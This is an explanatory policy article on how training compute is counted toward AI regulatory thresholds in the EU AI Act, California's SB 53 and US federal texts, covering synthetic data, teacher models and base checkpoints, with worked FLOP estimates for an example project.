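# What counts as training compute: synthetic data, teacher models and base checkpoints

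## What a training compute figure adds up, and where the count can start

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Lawmakers use it to identify models that need closer oversight. They set a compute threshold, above which a legal duty or presumption applies. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in the California and US federal texts. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold may have to notify a regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities or report incidents.

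Whether a model crosses a compute threshold depends on which operations are counted. Every counting rule includes the final run, the last large training run that produces the model. The rules differ on upstream compute, which is computation done before or outside the final run that benefits the finished model. For example, a developer may have used another model to write training text, trained a larger model for the new one to imitate, or started from the weights of an older model. In some projects, upstream compute exceeds the compute of the final run.

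### Counting operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP is an amount of work, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, is a chip's speed. Multiplying speed by time gives the amount. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a thousand A100s would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. In practice they would take longer, because chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data.

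A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in tables (matrices). It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a dense model, every parameter is used for every token. The chip multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total, so a forward pass, which runs the model on an input to get an output, takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, used this figure in its appendix on compute, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still uses it.

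Training also needs a backward pass. The computer compares the model's prediction with the token that really came next, then works back through the layers to find how each parameter should change. For every matrix this takes two more multiplications of the same size as the forward one. One yields the correction for the matrix's own parameters, and the other yields the error signal that the layer before it needs. The online textbook chapter How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* writes this out for N tokens and a matrix of P by M parameters: 2NPM operations forward and 4NPM backward, 6NPM in all. Since P times M is the number of parameters in the matrix, adding up all the matrices gives

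training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

A forward pass takes about a third of the compute needed to train on the same token. The difference matters for upstream compute because a model that is only generating text runs only forward passes.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same formula for large dense models. In one example, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

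The 6 is an approximation, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a paper that estimates the carbon emissions of training, puts the usual range of the constant at 5 to 8. The formula mainly leaves out the compute for attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on the tokens before it, because comparing tokens with one another involves no parameters. This compute grows with the length of the text the model sees at once. According to *How To Scale Your Model*, the ratio of attention compute to all other compute is roughly the sequence length divided by eight times the model's width (the number of values that represent one token inside the model). With a width of 8,000, attention adds an eighth at sequences of 8,000 tokens and doubles the total at 64,000.

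The Commission has a safeguard for this, though an odd one. Its guidelines treat a model as "large" if its number of parameters is significantly greater than one twelfth of the number of tokens in its input context. Read literally, that excludes almost nothing. A model with a billion parameters and a context of a million tokens would pass easily, even though attention would use far more compute than everything else. The condition makes much better sense if "parameters" means width, which the textbook derivation compares with sequence length.

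Mixture-of-experts models need a different correction. They send each token through only a few of their many blocks, so the parameter count should include only the parameters active for each token. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, applies the rule this way on its method page, *Estimation*.

When the architecture is secret, an outsider can estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed the chips achieved. For OpenAI's image model ImageGPT, Epoch AI multiplies 2,500 chip-days by a peak of 125 trillion operations per second and 30 percent utilisation to get an estimate of 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Utilisation is the weak point of this method. Epoch AI puts it at 30 to 50 percent for typical large runs, and choosing 50 instead of 30 raises the estimate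 by two thirds. The Commission accepts either method as long as the provider believes the result to be accurate within 30 percent. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, is stricter about shortcuts and allows only those that change the total by less than 5 percent. The Commission and the *Issue Brief* both count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision.

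Heim and Koessler think the exact method is not critical, because the compute behind the largest models has been growing about fourfold a year. The argument seems right for errors of 10 or 30 percent but much weaker for the choice of what to include, since leaving out a whole training run can change the total by more than a year's growth.

### Where the upstream inputs come in

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a very large body of text and other material, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge, which post-training then refines. Post-training methods include supervised fine-tuning, which is more training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning.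 In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, an automatic check or a human scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

Reinforcement learning already makes it hard to treat training as a single run, because the model has to generate attempts, using only forward passes, before they can be scored. Its share of training compute has also grown. Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind say in a joint article that pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. By 2025, they say, the compute used to train models to reason was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Reasoning training cannot keep growing that fast for long, but even a short period of such growth would be enough for post-training to catch up.

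The upstream inputs enter this sequence at different points:

- Synthetic data is training data that a model produces, in place of data collected from people or the world. Developers use it in pre-training as well as in fine-tuning, and the compute for generating it comes before the training that consumes it.
- A teacher model is a model whose outputs, or output probabilities, a student model learns to reproduce; the procedure is called distillation. The teacher is usually larger and has been through its own pre-training.
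- A base checkpoint is the saved weights of an earlier model from which further training starts. It takes the place of the random numbers that a model trained from scratch begins with.

Distillation and synthetic data overlap in practice, because a teacher that writes text for a student to train on is also a source of synthetic data. The *International AI Safety Report* uses "distillation" for training on a stronger model's outputs in general, while Epoch AI and its co-writers use it only for learning from the teacher's probabilities and classify generated text as synthetic data. If a rule counts one but not the other, whether the same work's compute goes into the total can depend on which label it gets.

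### Why regulators count compute at all

Heim and Koessler made the first full case for compute as a regulatory trigger, and most later arguments start from theirs. They argue mainly that compute tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between pre-training compute and a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability with greater potential for harm. Because each link is loose, Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk and want it used only as an initial filter, with tests of the model itself determining what the developer must then do. The Commission adds a more practical reason, which is that compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of data into one figure, so a single threshold can cover both.

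Developers also know the figure early, because a run on tens of thousands of chips takes planning and the plan contains the numbers that go into the formula. Duties can therefore begin before the model exists, when its abilities can't yet be tested. A study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), proposes that developers notify the regulator when they commit resources to pre-training.

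The last main reason is that outsiders can check the number. A company that rents out chips can confirm how many a customer used, and for how long, without seeing the model's design. So far such checks are mostly hypothetical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all depend on figures that developers report themselves, and have no independent technical means of verifying them. The paper also lists ways of getting around a threshold that regulators currently cannot detect, including distillation.

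Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to game because, for a given architecture and training method, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model. But a developer who distills from a good teacher or has better training text is using a different method. The final run can then be smaller without making the model less capable, because some of the work was done earlier, in training the teacher or preparing the text. If only the final run counts, their argument is much weaker.

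The scaling evidence is about pre-training, so it does not settle what should count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, leaving out fine-tuning and other post-training, and they give three reasons. First, scaling laws relate performance to pre-training compute, so there is no empirical basis for a cumulative total. Second, fine-tuning uses little compute, usually around 1 percent of the pre-training amount and 14 percent in the largest case they knew, apart from one small robotics model. Third, many developers fine-tune the same model many times, so re-measuring each version would be a heavy burden.

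The argument that compute used after pre-training is too small to count has become weaker. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a reasoning model, Epoch AI and its co-writers put reinforcement learning at about a fifth of the compute used to pre-train the base model. They also believe OpenAI built o1-high on GPT-4o with less than 10 percent extra compute, and o1-high scored 77 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, up from GPT-4o's 48 percent. Their compute figures are guesses, and part of the gain comes from letting o1 think for longer when it answers, which isn't training. Even so, another 10 percent of pre-training seems very unlikely to have produced the same gain. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can help a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

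Their point about evidence has held up better, but it weakens the case for a threshold on pre-training alone as well as for one on a broader total. If nobody has measured how capability grows with a total that mixes pre-training, synthetic data and a teacher's training, there is no curve to support a threshold on that total. A threshold on pre-training alone has a curve, but the curve describes fewer and fewer of the models the threshold applies to. Of the upstream inputs, only the base checkpoint fits the old evidence well, since pre-training that stops and later resumes is still pre-training.

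### Three tests for counting an operation

A rule-maker who wants to draw the boundary could ask one of three things about each operation.

**Did it update this model's weights?** This is the narrowest test and the easiest to apply, because the developer has a record of the training run. It counts the final run and excludes the teacher's training and the generation of synthetic data. The test is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, where generating the model's attempts changes no weights but the updates that follow depend on them. It is harder still for a base checkpoint, whose training set the weights that the new model inherits. Whether that training updated "this model" depends on whether the checkpoint and its successor count as one model or two.

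**Did it contribute to this model's capabilities?** Under this test, a teacher model's training counts, and so does generating useful synthetic data. The test comes closest to the reason for having a threshold, but it has no natural stopping place. The teacher may have had its own teacher, and a failed experiment may have taught the engineers what to avoid. Epoch AI and its co-writers add that researchers poorly understand how much each source of compute contributes, let alone how the sources interact, so the test can at best sort operations into those that count and those that don't. The test also excludes some work inside the training run. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recompute them, and the Frontier Model Forum leaves out the repeated operations because they add nothing to the model's capability.

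**Did this developer pay for it?** Bills and chip records make this test practical to audit, and it suits another aim that Heim and Koessler mention, keeping the burden on companies that can afford it. It would also count a lot of compute that the other tests exclude. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took about 10 percent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and about 23 and 12 percent at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over slightly later periods. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. The final runs' share of operations is probably higher than their share of spending, because research leaves chips idle more often than a final run does. But a checkpoint that another company gives away would count for nothing, however many operations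 went into it.

The choice of test depends on why compute is being used as a measure. A contribution test is better for tracking capability, a weight-update or payment test is easier to check, and a payment test is better for sparing small developers. Actual counts tend to mix these tests. Epoch AI's database, for example, includes the training of any base model that a new model builds on, records fine-tuning in a separate column, and leaves out the generation of synthetic data.

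### An example project

Suppose a company trains a dense language model with 70 billion parameters, and its final run covers 15 trillion tokens. The run does not start from random weights, and the company had help with the data and the training:

| Part of the project | Parameters | Training tokens | Connection to the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | 70 billion | 15 trillion | Produces the finished model |
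| Base checkpoint | 70 billion | 10 trillion | An earlier state of the same model; the final run starts from its weights |
| Synthetic data | | 1 trillion | Included in the final run's 15 trillion tokens; one generated token in ten was good enough to keep |
| Teacher | 400 billion | 15 trillion | The 70-billion-parameter model learns from its outputs |

The final run comes to

6 × (70 × 10^9 parameters) × (15 × 10^12 tokens) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

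of which forward passes make up 2.1 × 10^24 and backward passes 4.2 × 10^24. The total includes the cost of training on the synthetic tokens, because they are among the 15 trillion. It does not include the cost of writing them.

The final run alone stays under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Even if it used 30 percent more compute than estimated, the largest error the Commission accepts, it would total about 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP. At the original estimate, the project could add another 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP before reaching the threshold. Whether it does depends on how much of the compute used for the base checkpoint, the synthetic data and the teacher must be counted.

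## How the EU, California and US federal texts define the compute that counts

Whether the example project stays under a threshold depends on how the texts define training compute, and those texts differ in legal force. The EU's AI Act is binding, but most of the detail on counting comes from non-binding guidelines. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is also binding and has one sentence on what compute to include. The two US federal texts, an executive order and a proposed reporting rule, are not in force.

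| Text | Threshold (operations) | What goes into the count | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | 10^25 | All computation used to train the model, cumulatively | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU guidelines, test for a general-purpose model | 10^23 | Compute that directly contributes to parameter updates | Not binding, but the Commission enforces by them |
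| California SB 53 | 10^26 | The original training run and later modifications | In force since January 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Computing power used to train the model | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US Commerce Department proposal | 10^26 | A single training run | Not final when the order fell |

### The EU threshold and its recital

Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently do a wide range of tasks, has "high-impact capabilities" once the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Act classes a model with those capabilities as one with systemic risk. Its provider, the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market, must then evaluate it, reduce the risks it poses, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack.

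The only word in the article that bears on upstream compute is "cumulative", which Recital 111 explains. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital can't create a duty by itself. Under Recital 111, cumulative computation covers any work meant to make the model more capable before its deployment. The recital's examples are fine-tuning, pre-training and the generation of synthetic data. The principle that some upstream compute counts therefore comes from the legislators, and the Commission decided how far that principle extends.

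Taken literally, the recital would count the compute used in a failed experiment, because whoever ran the experiment intended to improve the model. It would also exclude any training done after release. The Commission departed from the recital on both points.

### Two meanings of training compute

The annex to the European Commission's guidelines gives "training compute" two meanings. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model", which is close to the weight-update test. For a model with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model has systemic risk, it is the cumulative amount, in which providers should as a general rule include all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. This is close to the contribution test.

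The narrow meaning applies to a much lower threshold. The Commission's indicator that a model is general-purpose is training compute above 10^23 FLOP plus the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. The duties at this level are lighter: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The consultation draft set the threshold at 10^22, according to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission explains in a footnote that its reference examples below 10^23 came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

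The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only an indicator of whether a model is in scope. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is out of scope, and a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can be in scope if it is general.

The example project passes this lower threshold early. A model with 70 billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 240 billion tokens, 1.6 percent of its final run, so counting upstream compute cannot change the result. The same will be true of most large models. The narrow meaning is convenient for a company training a model of a billion parameters, because it can take the count straight from its own training records. The Commission does not justify the split this way, but it does say it wanted a criterion simple enough to limit the burden on the many companies that have to check it.

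The guidelines prescribe the cumulative count for assessing whether a model has systemic risk. Otherwise the rule would be circular, because a developer would have to know whether the model has systemic risk before choosing the definition that helps to decide whether it does. In practice, a developer whose model is near 10^25 has to keep both counts.

The cumulative count also continues after release. The Commission says a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and includes all later development by the same provider, before or after the model goes on the market, so providers have to keep tracking the total. If a company releases a model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then improves it for a year with reinforcement learning, the model can cross the threshold while people are already using it. This makes sense as policy, because otherwise a company could release early and do the rest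 of the training afterwards. It is harder to reconcile with a recital that refers to activities "prior to deployment", unless each update is a new deployment. A provider could reasonably challenge the guidelines on this point.

### What the Commission leaves out

The annex also lists compute that "need not be included". The wording permits leaving these items out without forbidding a provider to count them:

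- Diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), provided it does nothing to improve the model.
- Compute that improves the model only through "lessons learnt by humans". The Commission's examples are exploratory research that leads to a more efficient training technique, and failed experiments in generating synthetic data whose results the developer throws away.
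- The training of auxiliary models. A reward model, which scores outputs during reinforcement learning, is one; a value function, which predicts how well an unfinished attempt will turn out, is another.
- The repeated operations that save memory during training.

Two further items on the list, publicly accessible synthetic data and the training of parent models used in distillation, concern the upstream inputs directly.

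Excluding diagnostic work follows from the general rule, since a test that changes nothing in the model adds no capability. Excluding experiments that only teach researchers something is a more deliberate choice, because research does improve models. It also accounts for part of the large amount of compute that Denain and Wu found outside the final runs. But one experiment may inform every model a company builds afterwards, and there is no obvious way to divide its compute among them. If the Commission counted research, each new model at a large company would be assigned an arbitrary share of the compute used for a whole research programme.

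That reasoning doesn't cover the auxiliary models. A reward model's training affects the finished model through the scores it gives, without people having to draw lessons from it first, and it plainly contributes to capability. The guidelines give no reason for leaving it out. Some items on the list are therefore exceptions to the general rule, which makes it hard to predict from the rule how the Commission would treat an unlisted technique.

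Several common cases are already unclear. The guidelines exclude the compute for training a reward model but do not mention the compute for running it on millions of attempts, which should count under the general rule. An evaluation that decides which of several saved versions a company releases is not obviously "purely diagnostic". The phrase about human lessons fits only when a person reads the results, so the exclusion does not fit when an AI system runs the experiments and adjusts the training method itself, even though the compute serves the same purpose. The Commission notes that the list may change as technology evolves, and this last exclusion looks like one of the first entries it will have to revisit.

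Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act counts floating-point operations, while the US thresholds count "integer or floating-point operations". The Commission's rule that precision does not affect the count does not mention integers. Developers often convert a finished model's weights to integers to make it cheaper to run, so the difference could matter more for generating text than for training.

### The 30 percent margin and the duty to notify

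The Commission tolerates an error of up to 30 percent of the reported figure because providers often have to estimate compute before training has finished. Providers must also document their assumptions and uncertainties.

The margin applies to the accuracy of the estimate and does not move the threshold. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP is claiming that the true value lies between 5.6 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25. The top of that range is above 10^25, but the provider does not have to notify, because the guidelines attach the duty to notify to the estimated value. The same is true of any honest estimate from about 7.7 × 10^24 up to 10^25. The guidelines do not call for rounding up. They also don't cover what happens when a provider has several defensible estimates and reports the lowest.

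The notification deadline makes it more pressing to settle what compute counts. Article 52(1) requires the provider to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the threshold, or after it becomes known that it will. Because Recital 112 relies on the fact that companies know their compute in advance, the European Commission concludes that providers should estimate the cumulative total before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is over 10^25, the two-week period begins, possibly before any training has taken place. If it is under, the provider has to track actual and expected use from then on.

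The final run of the company in the example leaves 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP of room below the threshold, so before starting, the company needs to know how much of its upstream compute will count, including compute for synthetic data it hasn't generated yet. If the total is too high, its notification must state the figure in FLOP to two significant figures and describe how the company arrived at it. Providers submit the notification through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a web page that accompanies the guidelines.

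Crossing the threshold creates a presumption that a provider can contest by showing, for instance with benchmark results or forecasts, that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The provider bears the burden of proof, and safety measures do not help its case, because in the Commission's view a model with mitigations still poses the risk being mitigated. The systemic-risk duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission will consider how far the total exceeds 10^25, among other factors, so an inclusive count can both trigger the presumption and make it harder to rebut.

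The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. If a provider fails to notify the Commission when required, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider. The duties then apply from when the model met the condition, even if the Commission found out later.

### How much weight the EU guidelines carry

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A company that counts compute differently isn't breaking the law merely by doing so, but it would have to persuade the Commission, or failing that a court, that its reading is right.

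The Commission approved the content of the draft guidelines on 18 July 2025. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), a summary on an Italian academic site about law and the life sciences, dates their adoption to November 2025 and reports the same thresholds of 10^23 and 10^25. The July text cites paragraph 115 for the definition of training compute, but the definition is in paragraph 118, presumably because paragraphs were added late.

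The thresholds have not changed so far. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) are mostly new deadlines and a ban on "nudifier" apps, and none is to the compute threshold. The Commission can still adjust the figure of 10^25 by delegated act, which updates parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), drawing on an internal note seen by the news service MLex, lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Moving the threshold would not by itself change what counts toward it, because the guidelines define that.

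The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and models that were on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties only since 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to request documentation, run evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

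The AI Office used the new powers within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests went to companies the Commission has not named and concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content. Neither set, as Mondaq describes them, concerned how providers count compute, so the two definitions and the list of exclusions apparently have not yet been tested in public.

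*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for imposing fines, up to a limit of ten years. If the Commission adopts them, the written assumptions behind a company's reported compute estimate could still matter after the model is no longer in use.

### California's single sentence

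Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Section 22757.11(i) of California's Business and Professions Code defines a frontier model as a foundation model (roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose model) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. That total must cover both the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

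California, like the EU, counts training compute beyond pre-training toward its threshold, although Heim and Koessler wanted thresholds to cover pre-training alone. A developer that uses a fifth as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training has to add that fifth to its total.

SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data, teacher models, evaluation or failed runs. It has no equivalent of the Commission's annex, so it provides no approved estimation method or margin of error. It doesn't define "original training run" or say when a modification becomes "material". It also leaves open how far its phrase about a "preceding" model extends to base checkpoints. SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, had more detailed rules on base checkpoints.

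The definition is probably best read as excluding upstream compute. The legislature named the training run and the changes that follow it, all of which change the model's own weights, while generating text or training another model does not. If the legislature had wanted the European rule, it could have copied recital 111, which had been public for more than a year. A broader reading is still arguable because courts often treat the word "include" as introducing examples, in which case upstream compute might count under the general phrase about operations used to train the model.

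The law's requirements apply to frontier developers, defined as persons who have "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and have used or intend to use more than 10^26 operations to train it. A developer that plans to pass 10^26 can therefore be covered from the first day of training. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish certain information when they release a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services.

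California's duties don't include reporting the compute itself. In the EU, a provider over the threshold must send the regulator its compute figure and explain the calculation. In California, the developer calculates the figure privately and acts on the result, and the state would normally see the calculation only in a dispute. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers. The lack of reporting hardly matters for a company that knows it is covered, but if a company close to the threshold concludes that it falls below, no official ever has to check its count.

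SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The legislature would have to act on the recommendations for them to take effect. Under the law, the department should consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and aim for definitions that let developers know early whether they are covered, that are simple to apply, and that outsiders can verify.

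Those aims favour a narrow count. Counting pre-training compute meets them well, but outsiders can't easily check how many tokens a company generated and threw away. A department that took the instructions seriously could still recommend counting some upstream compute, arguing that the definition should pick out frontier models, but it would have to trade one of its aims against the others.

### The federal trigger

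President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing powerful "dual-use" models, which could pose serious security risks. Until the department wrote its own technical conditions, the order applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Like Article 51(2), it referred to the computing power used to train a model, but it had no recital to explain what that meant.

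The department sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September, printed in the Federal Register (2024). Under the proposal, US companies and individuals would have had to notify the department every quarter if they had carried out, or planned to within six months, "any AI model training run using more than 10^26 computational operations". They would then have had 30 days to answer the department's follow-up questions. Officials thought between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds at the time.

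The proposal did specify, as the order had not, that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. The formula of 6 operations per parameter per token uses the same convention. Counting the pair as one operation would have halved every total.

Its larger change was to base the trigger on the training run instead of the model. The proposal defines "training or training run" as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", including techniques used in pre-training and in fine-tuning. This definition covers many kinds of training but doesn't make clear where one run ends. Pre-training and reinforcement learning could be two runs, since the model learns in each, and the proposal doesn't require adding their compute together. They could also be one run, if the whole sequence counts as one process. The explanatory part of the document describes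 the trigger as a run for a dual-use foundation model, while the rule itself covers a run for any AI model.

The definition gives clearer results for upstream compute, though probably by accident. Generating synthetic data falls outside it because the model is not learning from anything while it generates. Training a teacher is a separate run, which is reportable if it exceeds 10^26 operations but does not count toward the student's compute.

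President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. The revocation ended the order's instruction to collect reports, but the proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that still lets the president require information from industry. A later administration could therefore revive the idea without a new law, as long as Congress keeps that Act in force.

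Another federal text was more specific about which operations count. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued an export control rule covering the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule counted operations used for pre-training and any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not those used to collect and curate training data. Whether generating data is a form of collecting it is debatable, and a company that spent heavily on synthetic data would have argued that it is. The question never came up, because the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. No federal requirement to report models based on their training compute appears to have replaced either measure.

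The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 10^26 operations and added a second condition, a compute cost above $100 million, based on the "final training run" at market prices for cloud computing. It had a separate clause for distilled models. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's framework. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

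### Per run, per model or per developer

Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to pre-train a model and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. California's law counts both, and the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes this a frontier model. Under the Commerce Department's proposal, the developer would have had to report only if the two stages counted as one training run. In the EU, the developer should have notified the Commission before training started, because the planned pre-training alone was eight times the threshold.

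A count per run is the simplest to check, because each run has a recorded beginning and end. It is also the easiest to keep below a threshold, because a developer can stop at 9 × 10^25 operations, save the weights, and count any further training as a new run. The developer may not be acting in bad faith, since pausing, adjusting and resuming is normal practice.

Counting compute per model avoids that problem but requires a rule for when two sets of weights are the same model. The Commission treats everything one provider does after the large pre-training run as part of a single model. An old model under constant improvement therefore keeps accumulating compute, and may cross 10^25 with a small update that changes very little. California's text has no lifecycle rule, but its sentence about modifications has a similar effect for a single chain of versions.

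A count per developer could mean counting only that developer's compute toward a model's total. SB 53 leans toward this reading, since its definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute "the person has used, or intends to use". It could also mean adding together the totals for all of a developer's models, but none of the compute thresholds in these texts requires that. A company could train ten different models at 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, use 9 × 10^25 in all, and never meet the EU presumption. If compute is a proxy for what one model can do, that is the right result, since ten middling models don't add up to an advanced one. It looks less right if each model generates training data for the next.

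The first version of New York's act came closest to adding up compute across models. It applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. The amended act uses revenue instead, as California does.

The Commerce Department's proposal also had a reporting trigger based on hardware instead of training. Anyone acquiring or building a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, with fast enough connections between its machines, would have had to report it. At full speed such a cluster performs 10^26 operations in under twelve days. The owner would have had to report it whether the chips were running pre-training, training a teacher or writing synthetic data, so nobody would have needed to decide which of those operations count. But the government would have learned only what someone could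 train, and many of the reports would have come from cloud companies that rent the machines to others and don't develop models.

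## Compute spent generating synthetic data

Developers use models to generate part of the text that other models train on. In the example project, this takes more compute than the final training run. The European Commission counts most of this compute toward the EU threshold, while the California and federal texts do not mention it.

### Kinds of synthetic data

The World Economic Forum (2025) defines synthetic data to include the output of statistical algorithms as well as that of AI models. Organic data, by contrast, comes from real sources, such as people's actions on a website. It remains organic after being filtered or reorganised, as long as its core features stay faithful to real events.

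This definition takes in data that costs almost nothing to compute. A short program can print a billion addition problems with their answers. A compute threshold is concerned with data that a large model had to read or write, and the amount of reading and writing depends on the kind of data:

| Kind of data | What the model reads | What the model writes | Synthetic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text written from scratch | A short prompt | The whole text | Yes |
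| Rephrased web text | The original page | A new version, often about as long | Mostly: a person supplied the facts, a model the wording |
| Filtered or labelled real data | Every document considered | A score or a label | No, apart from the labels |
| Attempts in reinforcement learning | A task | Its own attempt at the task | Yes, but it arises during training |

Developers use models to rephrase web pages into cleaner prose or a more useful format, such as questions with answers. How closely the result follows the original page matters little when calculating compute, because the model still generates every word. A model that filters data adds nothing to the training data except perhaps a label, but it may process far more text than a generator would produce.

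### The cost of a kept token

A model generates text one token at a time. It processes the prompt, produces a token, takes that token as its next input, and carries on. The computer stores the intermediate results for earlier tokens, so each token passes through the model only once. Writing a token therefore costs about the same as reading one, a single forward pass at 2 operations per parameter:

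generation compute ≈ 2 × generator parameters × tokens generated.

Developers usually keep only some of the output. The yield is the share they keep, so the number of tokens generated is the number kept divided by the yield:

generation compute ≈ 2 × generator parameters × tokens kept ÷ yield.

Training on a token once takes 6 operations for each parameter of the student. Dividing the cost of writing a kept token by the cost of training on it gives

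writing ÷ training = (generator parameters ÷ student parameters) ÷ (3 × yield).

If the developer keeps all the synthetic data, generating it takes as much compute as training on it when the generator is three times the student's size. If the developer keeps only a third, the two are equal when the generator is the same size as the student. In the example project, the generator is 5.7 times the student's size and the developer keeps 10 percent of its output, so each kept token takes about 19 times as much compute to generate as to train on.

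The formula leaves out the prompt, which the generator processes at the same 2 operations per parameter per token. For text written from scratch, the prompt may be a sentence or two and adds little compute. For rephrasing, the prompt contains the whole original page, so compute roughly doubles. If a developer stores the intermediate results from processing a page and reuses them to generate ten versions, the prompt adds only about a tenth to the compute used for generation.

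Hidden reasoning can have a much larger effect, because many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a developer may train only on the answers. Suppose a generator writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning before each 1,000-token answer, and the developer keeps half of the answers. The yield is 50 percent in answers but 10 percent in tokens. The formula uses the yield in tokens, so a company that used the yield in answers would report a fifth of the true compute.

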